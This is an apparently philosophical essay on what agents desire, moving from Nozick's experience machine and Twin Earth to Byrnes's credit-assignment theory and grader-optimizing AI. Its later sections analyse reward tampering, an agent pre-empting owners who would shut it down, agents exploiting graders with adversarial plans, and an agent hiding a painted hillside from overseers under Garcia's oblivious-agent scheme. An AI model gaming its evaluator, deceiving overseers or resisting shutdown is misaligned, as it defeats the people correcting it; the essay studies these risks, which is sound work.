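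The prison result is the most striking but the least informative, because people have good reasons to avoid prison. Monaco is a better test, because students who wanted either pleasure or reality had a reason to go there. Half of the students still stayed in the machine, so something else made them prefer the life they had.

It is less clear how much of the refusal this explains. De Brigard did not put Nozick's original question to his own students, and the prison version had only 24 respondents. Basil Smith objected that the reversed stories treat relationships differently from Nozick's. Somebody who leaves the machine may lose everyone she knows, and reluctance to do that need not be irrational. Weijers's earlier survey about Boris provides a cleaner comparison. When Boris had divided his life between the machine and reality, 75 of 124 students recommended the machine. When he had only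 been offered a place, 45 of 93 did. The gap of 12 percentage points is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, challenged the conclusion. Boris's life in the machine is far more enjoyable, so somebody can recommend it and still think that contact with reality matters. Rowland made the two lives equally pleasant and asked 81 people recruited online to choose between them, and 73 chose reality. The survey offered no option for "it makes no difference", but only one of the 73 gave an explanation to that effect. A more serious worry is that choosing reality meant giving up no pleasure. Anybody with the slightest doubt about hedonism would choose it, so the result is compatible with people caring very little about reality.

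The surveys cast doubt on the inference from "most people refuse" to "most people value reality more than any amount of pleasure". The conclusion about desire still holds because it is a weaker claim. It requires only that some people understand the offer and refuse it because they want the real thing. About 45 per cent of the students recommended reality to Boris even though it would give him much less pleasure, and it would be surprising if all of them had misread the story. But they were judging what was best for a stranger, so their answers are only indirect evidence of what they wanted for themselves.

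When Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced Nozick's experience machine with a pill that changes how people feel but not how they perceive the world, the share choosing pleasure rose from 29 to 53 per cent. A pill is also more familiar than the machine, which may explain part of the rise. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still thinks the preference for reality reflects psychological biases, and points to people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. But the friends they make there are real people, so Second Life is not much like Nozick's machine.

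### Twin Earth

If people can want more than experiences, something has to connect the state in the head with the thing outside. Putnam (1975) argued in *The meaning of 'meaning'* that the state cannot make this connection by itself.

Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, exactly like Earth except that the liquid its English speakers call "water" has a long and complicated formula, abbreviated XYZ. It fills the lakes, tastes like water and quenches thirst. In 1750, before anyone on either planet knew enough chemistry to tell the liquids apart, Oscar on Earth and his double on Twin Earth could have had the same thoughts and feelings. Putnam held that Oscar's word nonetheless referred to H2O and his double's to XYZ, because each man used "water" for whatever is the same liquid as the stuff around him.

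The water example has a flaw. Human bodies are largely water, so a person can't have an exact duplicate on a planet without any. Putnam's example of elms and beeches avoids this problem. He said that he couldn't tell the two trees apart and that his concepts of them were identical. His word "elm" still referred to elms, because other people in his community could tell the difference. If the two words were switched on Twin Earth, his double would mean beeches by "elm".

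Other philosophers extended the argument from words to thoughts. On this view, Oscar wants a glass of water and his double wants a glass of XYZ. What each wants in this sense is the *wide content* of his desire, which depends partly on his surroundings. *Narrow content* is whatever their desires share because the two are alike "from the skin in", as Jackson and Rey (1998) put it in *Mind and meaning*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* points out that the environment trivially matters to knowledge, because nobody can know something false. The dispute is over states such as beliefs, intentions and desires.

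Some philosophers deny that desires have wide content, and some who accept it think narrow content is needed as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* sets out Jerry Fodor's causal argument for narrow content. Oscar and his double reach for the glass in the same way, so the explanation should be something they share. Tyler Burge replied that we often identify a thing's powers by its normal environment. A surgeon might be able to swap a heart with an organ that pumps waste, but a biologist has reason to classify them separately.

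### Two agents in two woods

Suppose one forest agent manages a wood of real trees, while an exact duplicate of it manages a wood of replicas that produce the same sensor readings. Each agent has learned everything it knows in its own wood. They send the same orders to their fire crews and would pass or fail the same tests. Do they want the same thing?

On Putnam's account, the two agents want different things. The agent among the trees wants trees to stand, while its duplicate wants replicas to stand. The duplicate isn't deceived, because its concept has always been about replicas. If somebody moved the first agent to the replica wood overnight, it would still want trees and would mistake the replicas for them. So two agents could be in the same wood with the same internal states and want different things, because they have different histories.

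This verdict assumes that the agents' concept works like "water" and covers whatever shares an underlying nature with the samples. Some concepts instead cover anything that looks and behaves enough like the samples. We would probably have used "water" this way if the stuff in our lakes had turned out to have hundreds of different structures. If the agents' concept is of this kind, both agents want anything sufficiently like a forest, and either wood would satisfy both desires.

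To help tell these cases apart, we could give each agent a laboratory report showing that the other wood is made of something different. Because the agents are alike inside, either both will accept the other wood as a forest or both will reject it. If both reject it, they share a rule, roughly "more of what is around here", which selects wood and leaves in one place and polymer in the other.

Putnam (1982) says in *Comment on Fodor's 'Cognitive Science and the Twin Earth Problem'* that he would translate the Twin Earth word as "water", and that whether he added a footnote about XYZ would depend on why he was translating. The same approach seems right for the agents. We can treat them as wanting the same thing if we only need to predict their orders, but not if we care whether any trees survive.

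### Forests, or forests and plastic trees

It is harder to say what a concept is about when a single agent living among real trees also applies it to plastic ones, as in the plan that got full marks for a hillside of plastic trees. We need a reason to say that the agent has a concept of forests and sometimes misapplies it, rather than a concept of forests-or-plastic-trees that it applies correctly.

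The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* uses dogs to illustrate the difficulty. Causal theories start from the idea that a brain state is about dogs because dogs cause it. But a fox in bad light can cause the same state. If every cause belongs to the content, the state means "dog or fox", and a person who takes a fox for a dog has made no mistake. Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* observes that the problem also arises without a false belief, since the question "What kind of animal is named Fido?" can make somebody think of dogs.

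The same difficulty arises when a thought has a chain of causes. A dog produces a pattern on the retina, which then produces a thought, and we have to explain why the thought is about the dog rather than the pattern. Similarly, we can ask whether the forest agent's concept is about the trees or the camera image.

Fred Dretske's answer is that a brain state gets its meaning through learning. During training, a teacher shows the learner real dogs in good light, and the brain state acquires the function of indicating dogs. After that, a fox that triggers the state produces an error. Fodor objected that a fox would also have triggered the state during training if one had been present, so the learner might just as well have acquired the concept "dog or fox". One could reply that the teacher meant dogs, but then the meaning comes from the teacher's thoughts, and the theory was supposed to explain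 how thoughts get their meaning. Demski's bridge-building system, which learns from labelled examples, has much the same problem.

Ruth Millikan explains what a mental state is about by its biological function, which doesn't require a teacher. Suppose some rabbits have neurons that fire when a dog is near and make them freeze. These rabbits survive more often, and their descendants inherit the neurons. The firing is about dogs because the neurons were selected for detecting dogs. Millikan can say they weren't selected for detecting everything that looks like a dog, because only real dogs eat rabbits. On her view, desires also have functions, which are to produce certain actions.

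Nicholas Agar argues that if the content is whatever best explains the rabbits' survival, it may not be "dog" either, but something like "predator with such-and-such features". The theory has a different problem with machines, because the inspector's score would shape a trained agent as attacks by dogs shaped the rabbits, so the agent's concept might have the content "forest that the inspector approves".

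Fodor's own theory does without histories and compares causal links as they stand. The state means "forest" if three conditions hold:

- It is a law that forests cause the state.
- Anything else that causes the state does so only because forests do, while the link from forests does not depend on the others in return.
- This dependence holds at a given moment. It is not a matter of which link came first.

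Plastic trees trigger the forest concept only because they resemble real trees. If forests stopped triggering it, plastic trees would too, but forests would still trigger it if the agent learned to recognize plastic. Fodor called this *asymmetric dependence*, and it makes plastic trees a source of error rather than part of the concept's meaning.

Fodor's theory has trouble with this case because the agent sees forests through a camera. Suppose, for simplicity, that forests trigger the concept through a single kind of image. If that image stopped triggering the concept, forests would too. But if forests changed their appearance, the old image would still trigger it. The link from forests therefore depends on the link from the image, and by Fodor's conditions the concept is about the image. Fodor discussed this problem himself. Allowing many kinds of image doesn't solve it, because there may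 then be no single link on which all the others depend, in which case the theory assigns the concept no content.

### The forest, or whatever is the forest

"She wants to save the forest" is ambiguous even when everyone agrees on what a forest is. On the *de re* reading (Latin for "of the thing"), she wants to save a particular forest, however it is described. On the *de dicto* reading ("of what is said"), she wants a description to be true, for example that the forest belonging to her trust is standing, whichever forest that is.

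Suppose the trust swaps its wood for a neighbour's. If her desire is *de re*, she still worries about the old wood. If it is *de dicto*, she worries about the new one instead, and logging the old one would not frustrate that desire.

Although her *de dicto* desire contains a description, it is about the world rather than her concept, because the neighbour's trees satisfy it by standing. Swapping the deeds really changes which wood fits her description, while redefining "forest" to include golf courses would change only what the words mean.

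### Which outcome the concept picks out

A desire for a forest involves a representation and also concerns the world, since the representation is what makes it a desire for a forest and not for tea. Asking whether an agent wants its concept or the outcome presents a real choice only if the first option means wanting a state of the agent itself. People can want to feel calm or to believe that they are loved, and an agent can want its recognizer to give a positive result. Nozick's experience machine shows how to tell such desires from desires about the world, because it offers the experience of an outcome without the outcome.

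It is harder to tell which outcome outside the head a concept refers to. Dretske, Millikan and Fodor could disagree about the same agent, because Dretske looks at how it learned, Millikan at what its ancestors were selected for, and Fodor at what would happen if a causal link broke. Sometimes there may be no exact answer. Putnam remarked that "tree" has many borderline cases, and that the line between these and the clear cases is also fuzzy.

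The difficulty also arises outside thought experiments about other planets, as with Nora's tea. If somebody brings her a cup laced with arsenic, she may protest that this is not what she wanted, even though she had never thought about arsenic. A forester shown a hillside of plastic trees would probably say much the same. Philosophers disagree about what would make the forester's answer a report of what she had wanted all along, rather than an expression of a new preference she formed on seeing the plastic.

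## Ego-syntonic motivation

A forester who says that plastic trees are not what she wanted is claiming a desire as her own. A smoker who is trying to quit, by contrast, wants a cigarette but wishes he didn't. Psychologists call his craving *ego-dystonic*, and they call a desire *ego-syntonic* if the person accepts it as part of who he is. An agent that wholeheartedly wants a forest may still care about a favourable verdict rather than the trees, because people can be just as wholehearted about wanting to feel good. But the way desires form gives some reason to expect agents that want trees.

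### Desires that people disown

The term "ego-syntonic" comes from psychoanalysis, where English translators used it for Freud's 1914 word *ichgerecht*, meaning "in keeping with the ego". Clinicians now use it and its opposite, "ego-dystonic", to distinguish disorders that can look alike from outside. A man with obsessive-compulsive disorder may wash his hands forty times a day while knowing they are clean. He goes to the clinic because he wants the urge to stop, so the urge is ego-dystonic. A man with obsessive-compulsive personality disorder may straighten files until midnight and think his colleagues slovenly. His wish for order is ego-syntonic, and he is hard to treat because he doesn't want to lose it.

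In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described what it means to side with one of one's own desires. His unwilling addict craves a drug but also wants to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to be the one that moves him. Frankfurt called this further want a *second-order volition*. The willing addict has the same craving and is content to act on it. A *wanton* has no second-order volitions and does whatever he most wants to do. Frankfurt also distinguished wanting to have a desire from wanting to act on it. He imagined a doctor who wants to feel a craving for narcotics to understand his patients, but doesn't want the craving to make him take any.

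Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is only another desire. If a person can be at odds with her desire for a drug, she can also be at odds with her desire to lose that desire, so Frankfurt needs a reason to treat the second-order desire as hers.

Whether a person approves of a desire, whether it feels like her own, and whether it concerns something outside her are separate questions. A woman who starts taking an antidepressant may find that she wants to see her friends again. She is glad of the desire but attributes it to the pill. A person can also disapprove of a desire that feels like her own. In *[Intuitive self-models] 3. The Active Self*, Byrnes describes a tired person who decides to forget about being her best self and goes to bed. She wouldn't want to be someone who does that, but she doesn't blame the choice on an outside force.

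Whether an agent approves of a desire or regards it as its own doesn't determine what the desire is about. A jealous man may want his rival's barn to burn down and disown that desire out of shame, but only a fire would satisfy it. A woman who meditates because she wants to feel calm approves of her desire and regards it as her own, but a state of her own mind would satisfy it. Similarly, a forest agent could fully endorse a desire for high scores from its inspector.

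### How a concept becomes attractive

Byrnes's account of motivation starts with how a desire comes to be about something. He thinks that human brains work roughly as follows and that future AI systems may too.

The learner first builds a world-model by predicting what it will sense next. At this stage it has concepts of cake and of traffic jams but no preference between them. Then an unexpected reward arrives, and a process Byrnes calls *credit assignment* changes the *valence* (how attractive or repellent a thought is) of whatever the learner was thinking about just before. In one of his examples, he bites into prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake, and the sweetness raises the valence of his concept of eating it.

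After that, the learner plans by valence. When an idea comes to mind, the learner keeps it if its valence is positive and drops it if not. In *[Intuitive self-models] 8. Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions*, Byrnes finds the idea of driving to the beach attractive, but it reminds him of sitting in traffic, which he finds unattractive, so he stays at home.

*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes a model-based reinforcement learner as an agent with a demon in her head. She starts with no desires, and the demon gives her desires and edits them. It sees only the reward signal and her estimate of how well she is fulfilling her desires. If she rates a situation at 10 but the reward is −5, the demon makes whatever she was thinking about less attractive, because it doesn't understand the world well enough to do anything cleverer. Together they form a system that maximizes reward, but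 the agent herself pursues whatever desires the demon has given her so far.

Byrnes doesn't commit himself to one formula, but a rule that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed in 1972 for conditioning in animals fits his sketch. Let $x_i$ be 1 if concept $i$ is active and 0 if it isn't, let $v_i$ be its valence, and let $r$ be the reward. With a learning rate $\alpha$, each valence changes by

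$$\Delta v_i=\alpha\,x_i\Big(r-\sum_j v_j x_j\Big)$$

The term in brackets is the *prediction error*, the difference between the reward received and the reward the learner expected based on the active concepts. If the error is zero, nothing changes. Otherwise, the correction applies to every active concept, even those unrelated to the reward.

This process is crude and makes mistakes. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett describes feeling butterflies in her stomach on a date and thinking she had found love. That evening she discovered she had the flu. Credit also spreads from ends to means. Byrnes used to take out his phone to check Twitter, and after a while he was taking it out without knowing why. Similarly, a forest agent that flies drones to find fires could come to like flying drones.

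### Why the agent need not want reward

Byrnes gives three reasons why the demon need not end up making the agent want the reward signal itself, even though nothing predicts reward better.

One reason is timing. Credit goes mainly to whatever was active slightly before the prediction error. The reward signal arrives at the same time as the error, so it is unlikely to receive much credit. The taste of the cake, or the sight of the inspector smiling at a healthy oak, comes a moment earlier and is more likely to receive it.

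A child still wants candy after she learns about the signals in her brain because of an effect that Byrnes calls "finders keepers" and psychologists call *blocking*. Suppose that the forest agent's inspector enters a score of 8 whenever the trees are standing, and that the learning rate is one half. Over three visits, the valence of "the trees are standing" rises from 0 to 4, 6 and then 7, and it keeps rising towards 8. Later the agent learns how scoring works and acquires the concept "the inspector types a high score". Both concepts are now active at every visit, but the first already predicts a reward of 8, so the error is zero and the new concept keeps a valence of zero.

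The protection lasts only as long as the older concept keeps predicting the reward. Suppose loggers clear one valley and bribe the inspector to type 8. The agent knows the trees are gone, so it expects no reward, and the 8 raises the valence of "the inspector types a high score" from 0 to 4. At the next honest visit, in a valley where the trees still stand, the agent expects 12 and gets 8. Both valences drop by 2, to 6 for the trees and 2 for the typing. If bribed and honest visits keep alternating, the valence of the typing eventually reaches 8 and that of the trees falls to 0. So an agent can know for years how its reward works without wanting the reward, and then start to want it because its overseers reward the wrong thing.

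His third reason concerns *priors*, or built-in biases about which concepts can get credit for what. Rats quickly learn to feel sick at a taste that came before vomiting, and to freeze at a sound that came before an electric shock. They don't easily learn to feel sick at a sound or freeze at a taste. Byrnes suspects a similar bias towards simple functions of sensory input over abstract knowledge, though he says he is confused about how it works. Such a bias would make "certain signals in my brain" a poor candidate for credit, because people know of those signals only in the abstract. In the forest agent, the bias that steers it away from wanting reward could also steer it away from wanting living trees, because a patch of green in a camera image is a simpler function of the input than a living forest.

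### Weak and strong wireheading drives

Despite these considerations, the reward signal will still get some of the credit, because the agent will sometimes be thinking about it when an unexpected reward arrives. Credit assignment will then make the signal more attractive. Byrnes therefore expects an artificial agent to have the weak wireheading drive that he sees in people. The strong drive, in which the agent cares only about reward, would develop only if credit never went to anything else. Crediting a single reward to something else, such as eating cake, is enough to prevent it.

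Ruling out a strong drive is only a little reassuring, because the definition of one is so demanding. An agent that gives its reward signal a valence of 1,000 and the forest a valence of 1 has only a weak drive, but it would give up every tree for a slightly higher reward. The trust needs to know how the two valences compare, and Byrnes's argument doesn't determine that.

Like Ring and Orseau, he thinks a wireheading agent could be dangerous, because it may foresee that its owners will switch it off and repair it, and decide to act against them first. One of his suggestions is to find the concept of the reward signal in the agent's world-model and fix its valence at neutral. Still, he doubts that a robot whose reward comes from a remote control must want to seize the remote. Whether it does depends on which concepts it has credited for the reward.

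### The paper moon

To show how an agent could want something in the world, Byrnes asks readers to imagine that the person they most admire tells them the moon is the best thing there is. Suppose a young woman hears this at an impressionable age, and her thoughts about the moon take on a strongly positive valence. She gazes at the sky, collects moon-themed cards and applies to NASA. If a villain plans to blow up the moon, she tries to stop him. She can forget who praised the moon to her and still be motivated in this way, because she now finds the moon itself attractive.

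Suppose she could stop worrying about villains by taping a white paper disc to the ceiling and having a hypnotist convince her that it is the moon. Byrnes thinks she would refuse, because she would judge the plan by the values she has now. She would feel content in the future she is considering, but the moon she loves would be rubble. The state agent in the formal models refuses to rewrite its recognizer for the same reason.

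Byrnes's sketch of valence complicates the example a little. He suggests that the valence of a thought is roughly a weighted average of the valences of its parts, so a poster of the moon gains some of the moon's appeal, and a paper disc that stands for the moon should too. She refuses the plan because it also involves losing the moon, and Byrnes thinks, though he is unsure of the details, that the thought of an attractive thing disappearing has negative valence. If the moon were safe either way, she might well tape up the disc, since fans buy posters, but she would still have no reason to have herself convinced that it was the moon.

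### People who accept the paper

One of Byrnes's readers replied that people often accept the paper disc. Some bodybuilders inject synthol, an oil that swells the arm without building muscle. People who value harmony among their friends may avoid every quarrel until none of their conflicts can be resolved. The reader thinks people can value only what they can perceive, so someone who can't tell a happy smile from a pained one can in practice care only about upturned mouths.

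The reader also argued that an agent with a shallow value will act to keep it. Suppose a man has always believed that a disc on his ceiling is the moon, and a friend tells him that it is paper. The friend is in effect asking him to protect a rock far out of his reach instead of something above his bed. He judges this proposal by his present values, and by those he already has a moon, so he would be giving up a safe one for one he may lose. His values keep him loyal to the disc, just as the woman's kept her loyal to the moon.

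Byrnes answered that the reader had conflated several different failures. The bodybuilder may want enormous arms, in which case the oil gives him what he wants, even if that is unwise. The peacemaker may be putting a short-term wish for a quiet evening ahead of a long-term wish for good friendships, or may not realize that avoiding quarrels makes things worse. Byrnes also denied that people can care only about what they perceive, since he sees nothing to stop him from caring about creatures too far away for him ever to observe.

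The reader is right that judging plans by present values protects shallow goals as well as deep ones, and it didn't stop the state agent from covering a hillside with plastic trees. But the reader overstates how much it protects shallow goals. The man with the disc may not take his friend's remark as a proposal to change his values. If he loves the thing astronauts walked on, he will learn from the remark that it isn't on his ceiling and take the paper down. Similarly, Putnam couldn't recognize an elm, but by "elm" he still meant the trees that other people could identify. The man will keep the disc up only if he cares about whatever looks like the moon from his bed.

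Byrnes and the reader also disagreed about a child who loves sweets, eats too many and gets sick. Byrnes thought the child really did want the sweets, and that his brain then responded to the sickness by changing what he wanted. The reader preferred to call the desire ill-considered from the start because, unknown to the child, it was in service of a healthy body. Byrnes prefers his own description for AI because an agent acts on the desires it has at the time, and if it releases a plague, being horrified afterwards doesn't help the people who caught it.

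### Self-deception and addiction

Self-deception challenges the moon example more than synthol does. A man who finds a lump in his neck might not go to the doctor. He would refuse a pill that made him feel sure of his health while a tumour grew, yet for months he manages to believe that he is probably fine.

Byrnes's account can explain this, because the man never considers a plan to deceive himself. Each time he thinks of the lump, the thought is unpleasant, so he drops it. In *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions*, Byrnes describes someone in a warm bed who looks for reasons to believe that five more minutes will do no harm. The comfort of the pillow prompts the search, which may produce a convenient belief.

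So an agent's present values protect it only from false beliefs it would have to choose to acquire. A forest agent built on these lines might refuse to edit its memory but still never send a drone over the northern ridge, because the thought of beetles there has negative valence. The formal models rule this out by assuming that the agent's beliefs don't depend on its utility function. But in a learner that keeps or drops thoughts according to their valence, desires can influence beliefs all the time. This influence has limits, at least in people, who also worry about things they would rather not think about.

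Addiction tests the claim that understanding a reward doesn't make a person want it. Byrnes, who has never taken cocaine, is confident that it would give him very intense feelings, but he is mostly indifferent to taking it. People get addicted by using cocaine, not by reading about dopamine, and he infers that credit assignment responds strongly to actual rewards and hardly at all to descriptions of them. On this view, a person's present values protect her from addiction until the first dose, which changes those values. Byrnes is afraid to try tobacco, even though he has heard that it helps people concentrate.

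An artificial learner would face the same risk when it explores. It might never decide to tamper with its reward, but if it did so once by accident, credit assignment would make tampering attractive. Another reader thought that intelligence alone would lead an agent to tamper. On this view, if a button delivers the reward, an unintelligent agent will enjoy videos of the button, a smarter one will want the real button, and a still smarter one will notice the wire behind it. Byrnes answered that the videos lose their appeal because no reward follows them, while the wire has no appeal until the agent has tried it. An agent that loves the button may object to cutting into the wall to reach the wire, since that would ruin the button.

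The reader also suggested that people stay attached to real things because evolution did much of the learning for them. If so, the fact that most people don't take cocaine is weaker evidence about a machine that has to learn everything from its own rewards. Byrnes agrees that evolution gave people innate drives, but he thinks ordinary reward learning already attaches desires to things in the world.

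His own account leaves the designer with a problem, because the demon has to bring the agent's desires close to the reward function but not into perfect agreement with it. The desires stay random unless the demon brings them close, but if they ever agreed perfectly, the agent would also value the situations in which it has seized control of the reward.

### The Active Self

An addicted person's craving may be stronger than any wish she would call her own, even though the same process of credit assignment produces both. To explain why she disowns the craving, Byrnes distinguishes in *The Active Self* between thinking of something and thinking of oneself doing it. He writes $X$ for a thought such as smoking a cigarette, and $S(X)$ for the self-reflective thought "me smoking a cigarette". For a man trying to quit, $X$ has positive valence and $S(X)$ negative. The valences can be reversed for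 an ice-cold shower. Somebody may like the thought of being a person who takes one, then walk into the bathroom and find that she can't make herself do it.

The valence of $S(X)$ matters because long, cunning plans usually have to account for the planner's own mind. The man who is trying to quit smoking might think of driving to his friend Jo's house, where the smell of smoke would wear down his resolve. To follow that plan, he has to think of himself as giving in, and that thought is unpleasant enough to stop him. He can still empty his father's bag, take a cigarette and put everything back, as long as he does it too quickly to reflect. So a craving can produce a plan with several steps, but Byrnes thinks that sustained, sophisticated planning almost always means that $S(X)$ is attractive.

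People explain this planning to themselves by supposing that somebody inside them is doing it. Byrnes compares this to watching a friend drink coffee. We can't predict exactly how her hand will move, but we can predict that the coffee will reach her mouth, so we say that she wants it. People's own thoughts also reach predictable outcomes through surprising steps, so they suppose that something inside them does the wanting. Byrnes called it the "homunculus" until January 2026, when he renamed it the *Active Self*. His 2026 essay *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* identifies ego-syntonic desires with the wants that people ascribe to the Active Self. If someone has been planning not to scratch an itch but scratches it anyway, she blames an urge from outside the Active Self.

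In the everyday picture, decisions begin in the Active Self, with no prior cause. Byrnes doubts that anything real matches this picture, because everything a brain does has causes. People readily accept this about hunger, which they can blame on a hormone from an empty stomach. Byrnes thinks the desire for justice has a similar source, in brain cells probably a centimetre or two from the ones that detect the hormone. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he supports this with a thought experiment about MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind. If its reward function always returned zero, MuZero would make random moves forever and never come to pursue justice.

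He also points to people who don't have exactly one Active Self. Some people with dissociative identity disorder have several. Some long-term meditators report that they have none and that their lives simply unfold, yet some of these meditators energetically write books or pursue tenure. Evidently, people can be motivated without believing that somebody inside them is in charge.

These arguments work against an uncaused chooser, but Frankfurt's account doesn't require one. Byrnes also doesn't deny the facts that the Active Self is supposed to explain. The man who is trying to quit smoking finds the thought of himself smoking repellent, and "ego-dystonic" can name that fact about him.

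Byrnes's doubt is more convincing against the idea that an ego-syntonic desire must be authentic. He imagines an AI that brainwashes him into deeply wanting to make paperclips. He would then make clever plans to produce them and regard the desire as his own. He adds that people call the same kind of influence "counsel" if they like the result and "manipulation" if they don't. A person's endorsement of a desire is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tampered with it.

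### A test for machines

If "ego-syntonic" means that an agent experiences a desire as its own, then applying the word to an AI assumes that the AI has experiences. The pattern Byrnes describes requires a system that represents itself, has more than one desire, and takes its own future behaviour into account when planning, but it doesn't require experience. Such a system's desire is ego-syntonic in a functional sense if the system still pursues the desire when it represents itself as doing so, and acts to keep the desire.

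One could test whether a motivation is ego-syntonic. Suppose the forest agent works to keep the trees standing and has also picked up, through a quirk of training, a habit of flying drones over the lake. The trust could add a line to the agent's working notes saying that it is about to spend another hour over the lake, and see whether it still goes. The trust could then give the agent a control that weakens either tendency, and make sure the choice affects neither its reward nor anyone's opinion of it. If the agent weakens the lake habit and goes to some trouble to keep its concern for the trees, the habit is ego-dystonic and the concern is ego-syntonic, whereas a machine like Frankfurt's wanton would leave the control alone.

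Asking the agent would be less informative, because training can teach a system to disown a desire it still acts on. The test also has to account for habits the agent keeps only because they are useful. For example, it might keep the lake habit because the drones sometimes spot smoke. An agent with a single fixed utility function would pass trivially, because it has no other desire that could give it a reason to object. The state agent in the formal models is like this, so it can't have an ego-dystonic desire.

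The test relies only on behaviour, so researchers could try it on language models, which Byrnes's theory doesn't cover. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he describes the AI he has in mind as a kind that nobody has invented yet, with more in common with MuZero than with language models. He thinks language models get most of their abilities by imitation, and he warns against drawing conclusions about one kind of system from the other. A positive result in a language model would not show that the desire arose through credit assignment.

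The test also wouldn't show what the desire is about. An agent might pass because it wants a high score from the inspector, and it might protect that desire against retraining and plan years ahead to satisfy it. To find out whether the agent wants the score or the trees, the trust would need to give it a choice like Nozick's, which offers one without the other.

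## Aiming at the verdict of a recognizer

If the trust runs that test and the agent chooses the score, then the agent is aiming at a verdict. A designer might build such an agent on purpose, because making a good judge of forest plans seems easier than making a machine care about trees. Alignment researchers disagree about whether building one could ever be sensible.

### What the agent is after

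Say the trust trains a program on ten years of management plans and the marks that foresters gave them. The program is a recognizer. It takes in a description $d(a)$ of a plan $a$ and returns a mark, $g(d(a))$. The agent's final aim is a high mark, so it chooses the plan

$$a_{\text{verdict}}=\arg\max_a\; g(d(a))$$

where $\arg\max$ picks the plan with the highest value. An agent that wants the forest is like the state agent in the formal models. It chooses the plan with the highest $V_{\text{state}}(a)$, the score that its present utility function gives to the outcome it predicts.

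$V_{\text{state}}(a)$ reflects everything the agent knows about the consequences of a plan, while the program's score depends only on the plan's description and the program's training. Suppose the agent knows that a drainage ditch will kill the oaks in six years, but the program's training included no drainage ditches. The ditch then lowers the plan's value for the agent that wants the forest, but doesn't lower the program's score.

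The verdict agent in the formal models wanted a yes from its recognizer even if the recognizer had changed by then, so it could get one by rewriting the recognizer. Here the recognizer $g$ stays fixed. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who calls this kind of agent a *grader-optimizer*, points out that the grader doesn't have to exist. For example, the agent could judge a plan by how highly Albert Einstein would rate it after thinking about it for a while. Einstein is dead, so the agent can't bribe him, but it can still look for a plan with a flaw he would have missed.

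The agent can aim at the recognizer's verdict even if the recognizer runs on a server that the agent can't inspect, as a student can work out an examiner's tastes from old marks. A recognizer can also shape something that has no idea the recognizer exists. Birds eat the moths they can spot, so over many generations the surviving moths come to look like bark. This camouflage works because of errors in the birds' eyesight, without any moth trying to fool a bird.

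The trust could tell the student's case from the moth's by announcing that it has switched to a stricter program. An agent that models the recognizer will change its plans when it hears the news, while one that the old program merely shaped will go on as before until further training changes it. Turner's criticism applies only to agents like the student. He does not object to a trainer rewarding an agent for touching a diamond, because the reward strengthens whatever thoughts led the agent to the diamond and need not become its aim.

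An agent can move from one case to the other as it learns about its situation. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, discusses "helper" models that supervise a main system. According to the paper, a helper is more likely to be exploited if its output directly trains the main system, or if the main system has become aware of its situation. The risk is lower if the main system is trained towards a goal largely independent of the helper's reports.

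### Hiding the goal from the agent

If agents exploit recognizers they understand, perhaps a designer should stop them from understanding. Garcia (2024), in *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose*, proposes an "oblivious agent" whose utility function has a hidden part $w$. The agent can submit a possible state to $w$ and get a score back, but it can't read or change $w$, and it forgets the score once it has chosen. It also pays a penalty $k$, which grows with what it knows about $w$:

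$$u=w(s)-k$$

The agent can't delete anything from its memory, so once it has learned something about $w$, it pays for it permanently.

Garcia expects this agent to behave well because it avoids learning about $w$. The agent can infer what its designers want by modelling them. If it does something they dislike, they will step in and explain what it did wrong, which will teach it something about $w$. To prevent this, it does what they would approve of. Garcia claims that this works for any hidden function, even one unrelated to the designers' intentions, and that it works better as the agent becomes more intelligent.

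Suppose $w$ counts hectares that look green from a satellite. Painting the hillside scores 100 and guarding the forest scores 80. If the trust is certain to notice the paint and explain, the agent paints only if $100-k>80$, so any penalty above 20 will stop it. But suppose the agent thinks it can hide the paint with probability $p$. Assuming the hillside stays green even if the trust finds out, the agent paints whenever

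$$k<\frac{20}{1-p}$$

A penalty of 40 deters an agent that would escape it half the time. If the agent would escape 99 per cent of the time, the penalty has to be 2,000, and at 99.999 per cent it has to be two million.

Garcia replies that for any $p$ below 1, some penalty is large enough. This is true, but the designer has to choose the penalty before knowing how good a liar the agent will become. A more intelligent agent will guess the trust's wishes more accurately, which helps the scheme, but it will also hide the paint better, which undermines it.

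I think the claim about arbitrary hidden functions fails. Suppose $w$ counts delivery lorries, and the trust tells the agent that it should have saved the oaks. The agent learns about the trust's wishes but nothing about lorries, so it incurs no penalty and has no reason to avoid being told this. The trust could fix this by threatening to reveal $w$ whenever the agent displeases it, but the penalty would then be an ordinary punishment, which an agent can avoid by not getting caught.

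Hiding the function also doesn't stop the agent from exploiting it. The agent can submit many states to $w$ and keep the one with the best score. This finds errors in $w$ without the agent knowing how $w$ works, just as the moths found errors in the birds' eyesight without understanding it. Garcia acknowledges that the agent might do best by changing what its overseers want. He has run no experiments because he thinks no agent yet models other minds well enough, and he leaves open whether anyone could build the scheme into a language model.

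### Turner's argument

Turner thinks designers should give up on making an agent want a verdict, hidden or not. His worry is about *adversarial inputs*, meaning inputs that someone has selected because they make a recognizer err. His usual example is an AI that is supposed to make diamonds:

1. The designers build an agent whose final aim is a high mark from a grader, which estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce.
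2. Among all the plans the agent could propose, some produce no diamonds but get a higher mark than any plan that does.
3. A capable agent that searches for the highest mark will find one of these plans.
4. It will carry the plan out, because it wants the mark and has no further interest in diamonds.
5. An agent that wanted diamonds would have no reason to search for such plans and good reason to avoid them.
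6. So designers should try to make the agent want diamonds, instead of trying to perfect the grader.

The claim that every grader has such errors rests on the number of possible plans, which grows exponentially with plan length. The grader has to be right about whichever plans score highest. Turner is about 95 per cent confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an agent of comparable intelligence, and about 90 per cent confident even if the grader is reasonably smarter than the agent.

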